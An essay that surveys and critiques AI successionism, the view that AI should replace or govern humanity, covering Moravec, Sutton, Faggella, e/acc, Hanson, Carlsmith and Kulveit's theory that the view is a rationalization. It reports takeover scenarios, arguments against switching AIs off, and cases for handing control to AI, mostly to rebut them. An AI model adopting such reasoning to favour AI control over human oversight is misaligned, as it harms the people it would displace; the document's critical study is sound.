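# Is AI successionism a reasoned ethical view or a psychological rationalization?

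## What AI successionism is and where it came from

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. Its best-known defenders today are the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, the economist Robin Hanson and the effective accelerationist movement, whose members want AI built as fast as possible. Opponents consider the view morally mistaken, and some also consider it dangerous.

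People often conflate two questions about AI successionism. The first is whether the arguments for it are sound, which depends on whether AI minds could carry on what matters in human life and whether humans are justified in preferring their own kind. The second is why people come to hold the view. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) argued that the view eases the discomfort of people who build a technology they also have reason to fear.

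Four terms recur in the debate. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it is usually what successionists have in mind as an heir. Alignment is the work of giving AI the goals that its makers or humanity would want it to have; an unaligned AI has other goals. A moral patient is a being, such as a dog but not a thermostat, whose interests count morally for its own sake. Philosophers dispute whether an AI could be one. A rationalization is a justification that someone adopts because it is comfortable or useful, not because the evidence persuaded them.

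### The cause of a belief and its truth

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Suppose an engineer at an AI company sleeps badly over the risks of the work, reads that machines are humanity's rightful heirs, and sleeps well again. The relief explains why the engineer believes the claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists were right to keep the structure.

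The causes of a belief still matter. Someone making a debunking argument claims that a belief is unjustified because what caused it does not track the truth. If an engineer would have come to believe that machines should succeed humanity whether or not there were good reasons to think so, then the engineer's conviction is poor evidence for that view, and so are the convictions of a hundred colleagues under the same pressure. Any arguments they have put forward still need to be assessed. The same test applies to the wish that humanity should go on, which also has causes, in evolution and in family feeling.

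### Several views under one name

The name "successionism" is recent. The AI researcher Andrew Critch used it "for lack of a better term" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* in October 2024, and he defined it narrowly. In his sense, a successionist foresees that AI will form one or more new species that lead to human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepts that extinction. Someone who accepts only that AI will form new species is not a successionist.

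Critch estimated a chance of about 35% that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first very capable AI systems, and another 50% that it dies out through a slower process. In that process, the industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, grow at the expense of those that serve only people, such as health care and agriculture, until the economy can run without humans. Some people have to go along with this, and Critch used "successionism" to name the attitude that allows them to. Alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience, would not prevent this outcome, because the machines might be obeying successionists.

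The definition specifies a particular outcome but allows many motives. Critch lists attitudes that can lead to successionism, including anger at humanity for its treatment of other species, willingness to sacrifice humanity for a technologically transformed future, romantic attachment to an AI, and "AI parentism", the habit of seeing AI systems as humanity's children. The list also includes selfishness, as in someone who expects to die anyway and cares more about private goals than about what happens to everyone else. Shortsightedness is listed too, though this fits poorly with a definition that requires foresight. Selfish and shortsighted people need not have any opinion on the worth of AI minds, so refuting every philosophical argument for successionism would not change their position.

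Other writers use "successionism" for claims that do not involve human extinction, or at least not soon. Control successionism is the view that AI, not humans, should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Versions of it range from the idea that incorruptible AI systems might run parts of government better than committees do to the idea that humans should not make decisions at all, even about their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a world with AI minds and no humans could be at least as valuable as a human world.

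A person can accept control successionism and reject experiential successionism, or the reverse. Someone might want AI to govern the world because they are convinced it would keep the peace and share out resources more wisely than any parliament, yet doubt that a machine can feel anything and so regard a world without humans as empty. Someone else might think that AI minds could lead lives as good as ours, but that living people have a right to govern themselves. Neither is a successionist by Critch's definition. Even the second person's judgement that the two worlds would be equally good doesn't make it permissible to replace one with the other, just as the equal worth of two families doesn't entitle one to evict the other.

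Successionism also differs from simply believing that humanity should end. Writing in 2025 about extinction by superintelligence, the philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguished three kinds of view. "Equivalence views" hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, and "further-loss views" hold that something more is lost. The third kind is "pro-extinctionist views". A pro-extinctionist may want humanity to have no successors of any kind, whereas having successors is the goal for most people who argue for succession.

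### Moravec's mind children

The idea is much older than its name. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented intelligent robots as humanity's offspring. He argued from evolution. For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly all the information passed between generations. Humans added culture, which they keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and each year machines do more of the work of maintaining it. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. At that point, Moravec wrote, our DNA will be "out of a job" and the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

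Moravec also put a date on succession, within the lifetime of many of his readers. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) started from the retina, which sends the brain about a million results ten times a second. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of roughly a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a personal computer to reach that figure in about forty years, around 2030. The compromise factor is little better than a guess, and processing power alone does not make a mind.

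Moravec found the thought of being "grandly upstaged" by our artificial progeny disappointing, so he proposed moving human minds into machines. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans the brain of a conscious patient layer by layer. It builds a simulation of each layer, lets the patient compare it with the original by pressing a button, and then removes the tissue. When the skull is empty, the patient wakes in a new body. Moravec rejected the alternative of improving the human body by genetic engineering, arguing that an engineered superhuman would be a second-rate robot, with an advantage only in the eyes of "human chauvinists".

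If the surgery works and preserves the person, the biological species can disappear while the people do not, so it is hard to say whether Moravec was forecasting the end of humanity or its continuation. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) left it to the reader's "point of view" whether humanity would have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. In the essay, humans who stay on Earth have a long and comfortable retirement, with pensions paid out of taxes on robot industries. Only humans can vote, and Moravec expected "few qualms" about holding even superior machines in bondage, since their makers can build them to enjoy it. He was therefore not a control successionist about Earth in the middle of this century. The machines that inherit the future are those that have left for space, beyond taxes and human law, and in the long run they may well absorb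 anyone who stays behind.

A year later, in a *Wired* exchange archived by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would bring about our demise. "I don't consider it a demise," Moravec answered. He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. In the same article he said that he did not think humanity would last long once machines in space took an interest in the Earth, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The comparison with children does not fit such a takeover. Children outlive their parents, but they do not ordinarily take over the planet from them, and they are human too. Critch, who has met people who use AI parentism to justify sacrificing humanity, makes the related point that developing AI does not require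 that sacrifice.

The phrase has lasted, and Hanson took it up in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023).

Objections also came early. Brad Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review in *The New Yorker* that takes its title from a remark of Moravec's, noticed that Moravec first proposes to call a robot's success and danger signals "pleasure" and "pain", then drops the quotation marks and writes as though the words meant for robots what they mean for us. If the signals are only signals, the mind children have no experiences, and nothing in their future is good or bad for them. Leithauser's second worry applies even if the minds are real and the transfer works. Mortality may shape human life so deeply that an immortal being would not be human, in which case we would make ourselves extinct by becoming immortal. He also thought the book gave too little attention to psychology,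 and he found the field full of poignant hopes. One researcher, quoted in a book of the time, feared belonging to "the last generation to die".

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person associated with the view, because of an argument he had with Elon Musk at a birthday party for Musk in 2015. Page maintained that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Musk disagreed, and Page called him a speciesist. The physicist Max Tegmark recounted the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Frank Landymore, retells it from an essay that David A. Price published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 4 October 2025.

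The word "speciesist" comes from animal ethics, where it describes someone who favours their own species simply because it is theirs. Moravec had made much the same accusation with the phrase "human chauvinists", but "speciesist" carries the authority of a moral campaign. It also shifts the burden of proof to people who prefer humans, who must now justify that preference without sounding prejudiced. Discounting a moral patient's interests because of what it is made of is a prejudice, but the charge depends on digital minds having interests. If they have none, Musk was not a bigot for preferring humans.

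The story is weak evidence of what Page believes, because it is one guest's recollection of a conversation. "Natural" and "desirable" are also separate claims, and each would need its own argument. The words Tegmark recalled are consistent with control successionism, but they do not specify what should happen to humans after the next step, so they do not show that Page accepts extinction.

### Schmidhuber's cosmic succession

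Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose laboratories developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google and others used for speech recognition and translation. In a 2017 essay, *Falling Walls* in Scientific American, he predicted that AIs that set their own goals will soon look beyond Earth, because our biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light and most resources lie elsewhere. He expected self-replicating robot factories to transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. Moravec had proposed mind transfer as a way for humans to take part in such a future, but Schmidhuber argued that uploaded minds would have to change "beyond recognition" to compete. He concluded that humans will play no significant part in the spread of intelligence, "but that's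 OK."

People can predict this outcome without welcoming it. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay firmly opposed to the view, allows that a person might consider the end of humanity inevitable and take some comfort in the survival of AI, but it rejects the demand that we be happy about it and choose it. Schmidhuber is happy about it. In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, also from 2017, he said that "we should be delighted" to take part in the universe's next step toward higher complexity, and that it may not be desirable for humans to remain at the summit of creation anyway. He also said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him. By his own account, the ambition goes back to the start of his career. This counts somewhat against the idea that he adopted the view later to excuse the work, though people do not always describe their own past motives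 accurately.

The prediction that AI will replace humans and the claim that this would be good need separate support. Even if the universe has been growing more complex, that does not show that more complexity is better or that we should help increase it.

Schmidhuber does not, however, expect AIs to massacre humans. He told BCG, the consulting firm, that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, and that humans do not kill all ants just because humans are smarter. The comparison is less reassuring than he seems to intend, since builders pour foundations without regard for the ants. In *Falling Walls* he adds that life will continue to interest a minority of AIs, at least until they fully understand how it works, which does not guarantee their interest in the long term. He expects humans to lose their importance but not their lives, so he is a cheerful control successionist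 rather than a successionist by Critch's definition.

Price calls people with this attitude "cheerful apocalyptics". He had been used to dividing AI researchers into optimists, who think alignment is no great problem, and "doomers", who want to halt the work before a superintelligence exterminates us. This third group asked what the big deal was. Landymore describes Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as the most eminent of them. Sutton defends the view publicly.

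## The arguments for accepting AI as humanity's heir

Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave one argument that succession will happen and another that people should welcome it.

### Sutton: is succession inevitable?

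Sutton argues from four premises that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". First, no government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

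Patel accepted all four premises. The second and third are forecasts about research, and most people who worry about AI make them too. The first and last are easier to doubt. Countries with no common government have sometimes stopped a technology together, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though anyone who broke an agreement to stop AI would gain far more. The cleverest people do not reliably gain power, and they have never united against everyone else. Human dominance over other animals is better evidence for Sutton. But the people who build AI have at least some say in what it will want, whereas chimpanzees' ancestors did not build ours and had no say in what we would want.

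"Inevitable" may also be a stronger claim than Sutton needs or always believes. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, he debated the subject with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* lists among the points of agreement that history is full of unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter. The word also has political effects. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, warned in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* that people who accept advanced AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

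Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than is often assumed. A world run by people with technologically enhanced minds would satisfy it, as would one in which AI holds most of the power and ordinary humans live on. The argument therefore does not establish that AI will replace humanity, let alone that humanity will die out.

### Sutton: why welcome it?

Sutton told Patel that the possible successions include bad outcomes, thereby conceding that inevitability cannot settle how we should feel about succession. Death is also inevitable, and few people consider that a reason to welcome it.

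Sutton first argues that creating an artificial mind would be a human achievement, a success in people's effort over thousands of years to understand their own minds. He then takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. Until now, he argues, nearly everything interesting has been a replicator, which can make copies of itself without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. A designer who understands a mind can change it deliberately and quickly, and designed minds can go on to design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this transition. It feels to him that we can choose whether to regard the new minds as our offspring or recoil from them.

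However, a later stage isn't necessarily a better one. In the very long run the stars burn out, and nobody counts that as progress. The preference for design over replication is Sutton's own, and he needs to justify it. His most likely reason is that understanding is better than blind copying. By that standard, though, today's neural networks count as replicated rather than designed, because engineers can copy them perfectly but only partly understand how they work. Sutton considers large language models a dead end, so he could reply that he means later systems. But the trial-and-error learning he prefers also produces behaviour that no engineer wrote down, and often no engineer can explain it.

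Patel pressed Sutton on kinship, pointing out that the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls states or atom bombs anyway, and that attitudes to change depend on how good one thinks the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel then brought up the Bolshevik Revolution. A Russian who was right to be sick of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was coming. Sutton replied that a species on one planet should not feel entitled to control the long-term future, and that people who each try to impose their own future on everyone end up in conflict. That is a fair warning about ambition, but it doesn't answer Patel's point, because a person can decline to plan the next thousand years and still refuse to hand power to something with vicious aims.

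Sutton repeated the case in February 2026 in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. He wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The words "in which case" are the only link between the inevitability of AI and the call to embrace it. Courage is also a virtue in the face of disasters, so calling for it does not imply that the thing faced is good. Pride fits badly with inevitability, since it is hard to take credit for what would have happened anyway. Sutton also urged people to avoid centralized control based on fear and to seek decentralized cooperation, advice that is worth giving only if people's choices can alter the outcome.

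Sutton's political proposals are milder than his cosmology. In the 2023 debate, as Rifat reports, he suggested treating some advanced AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and called it unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves. He exempted systems such as self-driving vehicles. Agüera y Arcas supported him by saying that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, though the moa and the passenger pigeon are counterexamples. Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which he called very important. If he means this as a condition, billions of people would have to agree to succession, or at least be free to refuse it for themselves. But under his fourth premise, the most intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone consents.

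Sutton has been less careful elsewhere. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Perhaps there isn't, but someone who thinks DNA has no moral importance can object to killing people as strongly as anyone, because their DNA isn't what makes killing them wrong.

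### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella focuses on which AI would deserve to inherit the future, a question Sutton says little about. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, guests discuss what kinds of posthuman intelligence ought to steer the future. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the path of life. This is control successionism with a standard that the successor must meet. He organized an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

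Faggella argues that the successor must carry forward "potentia", a Latin word for power that he borrows from Spinoza. It covers all the capacities by which a living thing keeps itself going and acts on the world, including shells, claws, sight, memory, language and love. Life began with very little potentia and acquired more. Faggella sees no reason why this process should stop with humans, and he mocks the hope of keeping them in charge forever as the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". On his view, most of what is valuable lies in capacities that no creature has yet had.

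Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to have autopoiesis. Biologists use that term for a system's ability to produce and maintain itself, and he extends it to the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Neither an unconscious machine that filled the galaxy nor a conscious one that settled into a single pleasant state forever would meet both requirements.

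These conditions explain why he opposes rushing. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a race between companies or countries rewards whoever finishes first, whatever they have built. An unworthy successor could end humanity and replace it with nothing of value, and there would be no second attempt. Faggella therefore wants international coordination to slow the race, a policy that someone who rejects succession altogether could also support. When he discussed succession with the journalist Robert Wright in January 2026, the topics listed for Wright's *AI After Us* included scenarios to avoid and how successionism compares with accelerationism.

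The main objection to potentia is that any single quantity proposed as the source of value gives absurd results when maximized. Complexity is a popular candidate, since brains and societies are complex. One standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A short program can produce a million zeros, but no program much shorter than a random string can produce that string, so random noise scores highest. Entropy is highest in a uniform cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, is highest in a universe frozen at absolute zero. Critics suspect that Faggella gave an old word a new meaning because every familiar quantity fails in this way, and that only the vagueness of potentia keeps it from being refuted.

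Faggella's sympathizers reply that potentia was never meant as a number to maximize. They read it as open-ended development in which many different beings grow in their own directions, which rules out a universe of noise or gas because it contains no beings. This answers the objection that maximizing potentia could lead to absurd outcomes, but it weakens the case for replacing humans. If potentia is not a quantity, "more potentia" does not rank a future of machines above a future of humans, and someone has to make that judgement case by case. Valuing diversity also gives a reason to keep humans. If Faggella says that the greater powers should win regardless, he comes close to holding that whatever can dominate deserves to, and requiring consciousness would exclude only some of the unpleasant candidates.

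The objection also has limits. Its proponents often compare succession to replacing a forest with plastic trees that score higher on greenness. Anyone would reject the plastic trees, but some other forest could still be better than the present one. Forests in the eastern United States have lost most of their old trees to logging and nearly all their chestnuts to an imported fungus, and restoring both would be an improvement. The comparison shows that greenness is a bad definition of a forest's value, but it leaves open whether some successor could be better than us.

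### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Faggella wants to slow down until the heir is worthy, while effective accelerationists (e/acc) trust the process to produce worthy heirs. Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published an early statement of the movement's principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. Studio Dirt recounts that Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google.

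Jezos and bayeslord base their argument for e/acc on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter driven by an outside energy source rearranges itself in ways that absorb and disperse that energy better. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. They see evolution as a special case of this process, since more copies of an organism consume more energy. Intelligence, in their view, is a faster version because it finds useful patterns within a lifetime instead of over generations. They also regard companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the useful ones. E/acc aims to help this process accelerate and so to follow the "will of the universe".

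The movement gives humans no special place and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jezos and bayeslord expect that consciousness must move to other materials to spread to the stars, where most free energy is. They respond to the worry that the machines might be unconscious "zombies" by claiming that conscious forms of intelligence will outcompete unconscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this. Much of the appeal of their future depends on this claim, because a galaxy of efficient machines that feel nothing would fit their thermodynamic argument equally well.

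The physics supports this argument less than it seems to. England's best-known result concerns the probability p that a system changes from one state to another and the probability q that it changes back. The total entropy produced on average must be at least k ln(p/q), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bacterium that divides is very unlikely to un-divide, so p/q is enormous and the division must release at least a certain amount of heat. The result sets a minimum on the entropy produced by changes that are hard to undo, but it does not imply that the changes producing the most entropy are the most probable. A tank of petrol would produce a great deal of entropy by burning, yet it can sit unburnt for years. Dissipative adaptation is a further hypothesis about some driven systems, not a law about the direction of the universe.

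Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should favour what the universe favours. The argument first uses "favors" to mean "makes more probable". By the time Jezos and bayeslord write of the universe's will, the word has come to mean something like "approves of", and nothing in thermodynamics justifies that change. As David Hume observed, facts about what is the case do not entail what ought to be the case. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. The doctor's account of the nutrient cycle may be accurate, but it does not justify withholding treatment.

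e/acc's appeal to thermodynamics also gives people no reason to choose acceleration, since a treaty banning superintelligence would obey the same physical laws. If the tendency toward more intelligence is irresistible, e/acc's advocacy is unnecessary, and if people can resist it, physics doesn't show that they shouldn't.

Adding the premise that more intelligence and a larger civilization are good would repair the argument. Jezos and bayeslord come close to stating this premise when they write that anyone who seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe should not stay anchored to the human form. That is sound advice for someone with that goal, but the dispute is over whether to have it, and the physics doesn't help to settle that. The two writers also compare attachment to the human form with geocentrism, but geocentrism was a false belief about the Earth's position, whereas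 wanting one's grandchildren to live involves no belief about what is at the centre of the universe.

Their case against central planning holds up better independently. They cite Fisher's theorem, that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members, and argue that regulators who suppress variety also suppress adaptation. Economists have long made similar points about markets without appealing to the cosmos. A person could accept this argument, oppose most regulation of AI, and still want the beneficiaries to be human.

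### Hanson on value drift, and Carlsmith's answer

Hanson challenges people who fear AI descendants but look forward calmly to human ones, and his argument doesn't rely on a cosmic purpose. In an essay quoted at length in a 2023 forum post, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he asks why we are so willing to "other" AIs, or treat them as an alien group, and blames prejudice against metal minds and fear of change. He grants that endless technical and social change might take civilization somewhere we would hate, but argues that this would be true without AI, so AI isn't "the fundamental problem".

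With enough time, our biological descendants may come to care about things we would find worthless or repellent. This possibility, called value drift, is hard to dismiss. Human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and Hanson thinks competition and accident drove the changes more than moral reasoning did. He says that if we accept value drift in our descendants but dread it in machines, we do so out of partiality toward our own kind.

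The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in his essay series Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI. In his reconstruction, people who worry about AI expect machines to be more likely than future humans to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have goals whose pursuit would leave the future without value. Hanson denies both claims, arguing that AIs will resemble us more than the worriers expect and that future humans will resemble us less.

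Carlsmith thinks the first half of Hanson's argument needs more support. Hanson expects AIs to have a roughly human outlook because companies will shape them to fill human jobs and customers will choose among them. He also expects law and incentives to restrain them as they restrain us. But a machine can do a job well without sharing the values of the person who used to do it. Laws restrain people partly because no group can ignore everyone else, and that may stop being true once AIs hold most of the military and economic power. One reader of Hanson's essay replied that existing methods could not even roughly choose an AI's values, while another replied that GPT-4's behaviour suggested they could.

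This answer does not address Hanson's further argument that AIs may be no more united than clever people are. They would have different makers, owners and purposes, and future struggles for power might set mixed groups of humans and machines against one another. That would make a coordinated takeover less likely, but it is less reassuring about the long run, because humans can lose their place even if AIs compete with one another.

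Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were as alien to us as a "paperclipper", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. If so, someone who cares whether the future is good should conclude that it needs more steering. The reasons to worry about drift in human values also apply to AI values, so the risk of one is no reason to worry less about the other.

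Hanson's supporters can argue that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. Even a race that loved suffering would be grateful that nobody had interfered. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, had they been able to think it through. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, then preventing abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims. This is a good argument for leaving the future free to learn, but Hanson cannot use it, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values. The e/acc argument that we owe our existence to ancestors who did not fear their own evolutionary offshoots also fails, because almost any descendants would be glad of the process that produced them.

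Carlsmith responds to the charge of speciesism by observing that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and do not mind that they are made of silicon. They fear what the machines might do. Fearing a neighbour who likes murder is not bigotry, even if he belongs to another species, and liberal tolerance has always had such limits. This answers the charge for anyone whose fear is about conduct, but not for someone who would prefer humans even to machines that were kind, conscious and wise.

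Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with one generation deciding what later ones will value, and he worries about where the desire for control leads. But people can steer future values without fixing today's opinions forever, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection. Influencing which beings come to exist is not brainwashing either, although altering an existing AI's values comes closer to it. Hanson himself wrote in 2023 that central powers strong enough to control change worldwide "may be a proposal worth considering". The two therefore disagree less about logic than about whether such control would be worse than the drift it prevents.

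An essay from Forethought, a research organization, uses value drift to support handing decisions to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that future values will differ greatly from ours with or without the handover, so the prospect of alien values is no special objection to it, and the handover only has to turn out better than a mediocre default. This is a better use of the premise than Hanson's, because it compares two futures instead of excusing one by pointing to the other. The comparison still depends on how far and how fast values would drift in each future, and on whether the AIs really do pursue the good. The essay also proposes a bargain in which present human values govern our region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. AI could then inherit most of the universe without displacing anyone.

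Both men have since been guests on Faggella's podcast. In his summary of the episode *Robin Hanson*, Faggella says Hanson warns that our civilization is losing the capacity to adapt and will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive successor. According to the summary of *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith thinks the successor worth hoping for is a wiser civilization that still includes humanity and uses AI to think more clearly.

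## The argument that successionism is a rationalization

The main text of Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) proposes a theory of why people repeat successionist claims and leaves aside whether the claims are true. Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and gives brief counter-arguments in an appendix.

### Kulveit's theory

Ideas can spread because they help the people who hold them, because they include an instruction to convert others, or because they do well on social media. Kulveit focuses on ideas that spread because they relieve tension. He draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. A new idea can reduce error by improving predictions, as when someone learns which clouds bring rain. It can also settle a conflict between a person's existing beliefs,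 or between a belief and a course of action. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict cognitive dissonance.

When many people feel the same dissonance, many will be receptive to an idea that removes it. People recombine what they have read and repeat the versions that others adopt, so satisfying ideas accumulate without anyone having to design them. Kulveit compares this process to a search algorithm and concludes that some ideology will certainly emerge to resolve the dissonance, though it's hard to predict which.

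Kulveit names five tensions that AI creates. The first is the builder's dilemma, in which people who know the arguments for AI risk are speeding up the technology, while almost everyone wants to see themselves as the hero. The second is the sadness of obsolescence, or grief at the prospect of machines outdoing human work and thought. The third is the dread of existential catastrophe, which is painful to dwell on. The fourth is the fear of being on the wrong side of history, which draws people toward whatever looks certain to win. The fifth is the conflict between warnings about AI and the habit of equating technology with progress, which has served people well for centuries. He expects the pressure from these tensions to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as superhuman AI approaches.

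Kulveit argues that a successful ideology must therefore let AI builders believe that they are heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism can do this by drawing on existing ideas. Disgust at human cruelty and guilt over the environment make the loss of humanity seem smaller. Campaigns against racism and speciesism make defending humans seem like bigotry, and comparing AIs to children makes it seem normal for them to inherit the world. Talk of inevitable progress makes humanity's defeat seem destined. Kulveit also sees echoes of Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists in the celebration of the strong replacing the weak. Chatbots are a new influence, because those that claim to be conscious can lead users to protect them and to spread softer versions of the view, about partnership and AI rights.

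Dissonance explains why builders would want a comforting story better than it explains why they would choose successionism. Kulveit lists several other stories: that good people should build AI before bad people do, that safety work has to happen at the frontier, and that the risk is low anyway. Each lets builders think well of themselves without accepting the death of everyone they know. Someone looking only for comfort should prefer these, and Kulveit agrees that successionism is a less common outcome. Something besides dissonance, perhaps temperament or the arguments for successionism, must separate the engineers who become successionists from those who settle for one of the other stories.

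The psychological evidence is also weaker than Kulveit assumes. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger, who had proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance, and a colleague gave students an hour of dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. Students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who received only $1 had to persuade themselves that the tasks were enjoyable. If that's right, the very high pay at AI labs should reduce their employees' need to persuade themselves. In a related 2024 study, 39 laboratories asked nearly 5,000 people to write essays in favour of a policy they opposed. Their opinions did move toward the essays, but people who felt free to refuse moved no more than people who did not, contrary to the theory's prediction.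 It remains plausible that opinions follow actions, but it is less certain that they do so to relieve discomfort.

### How many people in AI hold the view?

The only numbers come from *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, in which Critch wrote that, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Many of them told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. Critch has good reason to take such remarks seriously, but his estimate is a rough impression, since the range is wide and his acquaintances are not a random sample.

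Critch has also given estimates by motive, which appear in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter and nearly all species die out eventually. If the two groups don't overlap, they total 15%, which is above the top of his other range.

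Critch's post does not contain the dissonance theory, and most of the six attitudes to which he traces successionism have little to do with comfort:

- Egoism or tribalism. Someone who cares only about private goals, or those of a tribe, has no guilt to relieve.
- Shortsightedness. This may keep distress away, but only because the person isn't looking.
- Misanthropy. A person who wants to punish humanity is angry, and the extinction is the aim, not an embarrassment to explain away.
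- Sacrificial transhumanism. The hope of a transformed future could console a builder, or it could be an ideal that led the person into AI in the first place.
- Sacrificial romanticism with AI. Critch says that loving a machine can romanticize the acceptance of one's own death, which does sound like comfort.
- Sacrificial AI parentism. It turns extinction into an ordinary change of generations, and is the best fit for Kulveit's theory.

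So two of the six are clearly consoling and a third may be. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which more people want to destroy humanity. Their motives are justice for past evils, a fresh start without humanity's flaws, an end to suffering, and the enjoyment of power, but not relief from guilt over building AI.

Landymore quotes Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who moves in the same circles as successionists, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that they are few but hold very influential positions. Lanier also said they regard the preference for people over AI as a "reprehensible mind virus", so they too explain their opponents' beliefs as an infection.

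Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium in New York, as did staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. He was okay with it "on the cosmic level." This is the best single example of what Kulveit describes, because the conclusion is soothing and the reasoning is thin. A library also preserves human text, and nobody thinks that makes it acceptable to kill people. But he may have been giving a casual version of a view he had thought through, and remarks at an invitation-only event on worthy successors don't show how common the view is among the guests' colleagues.

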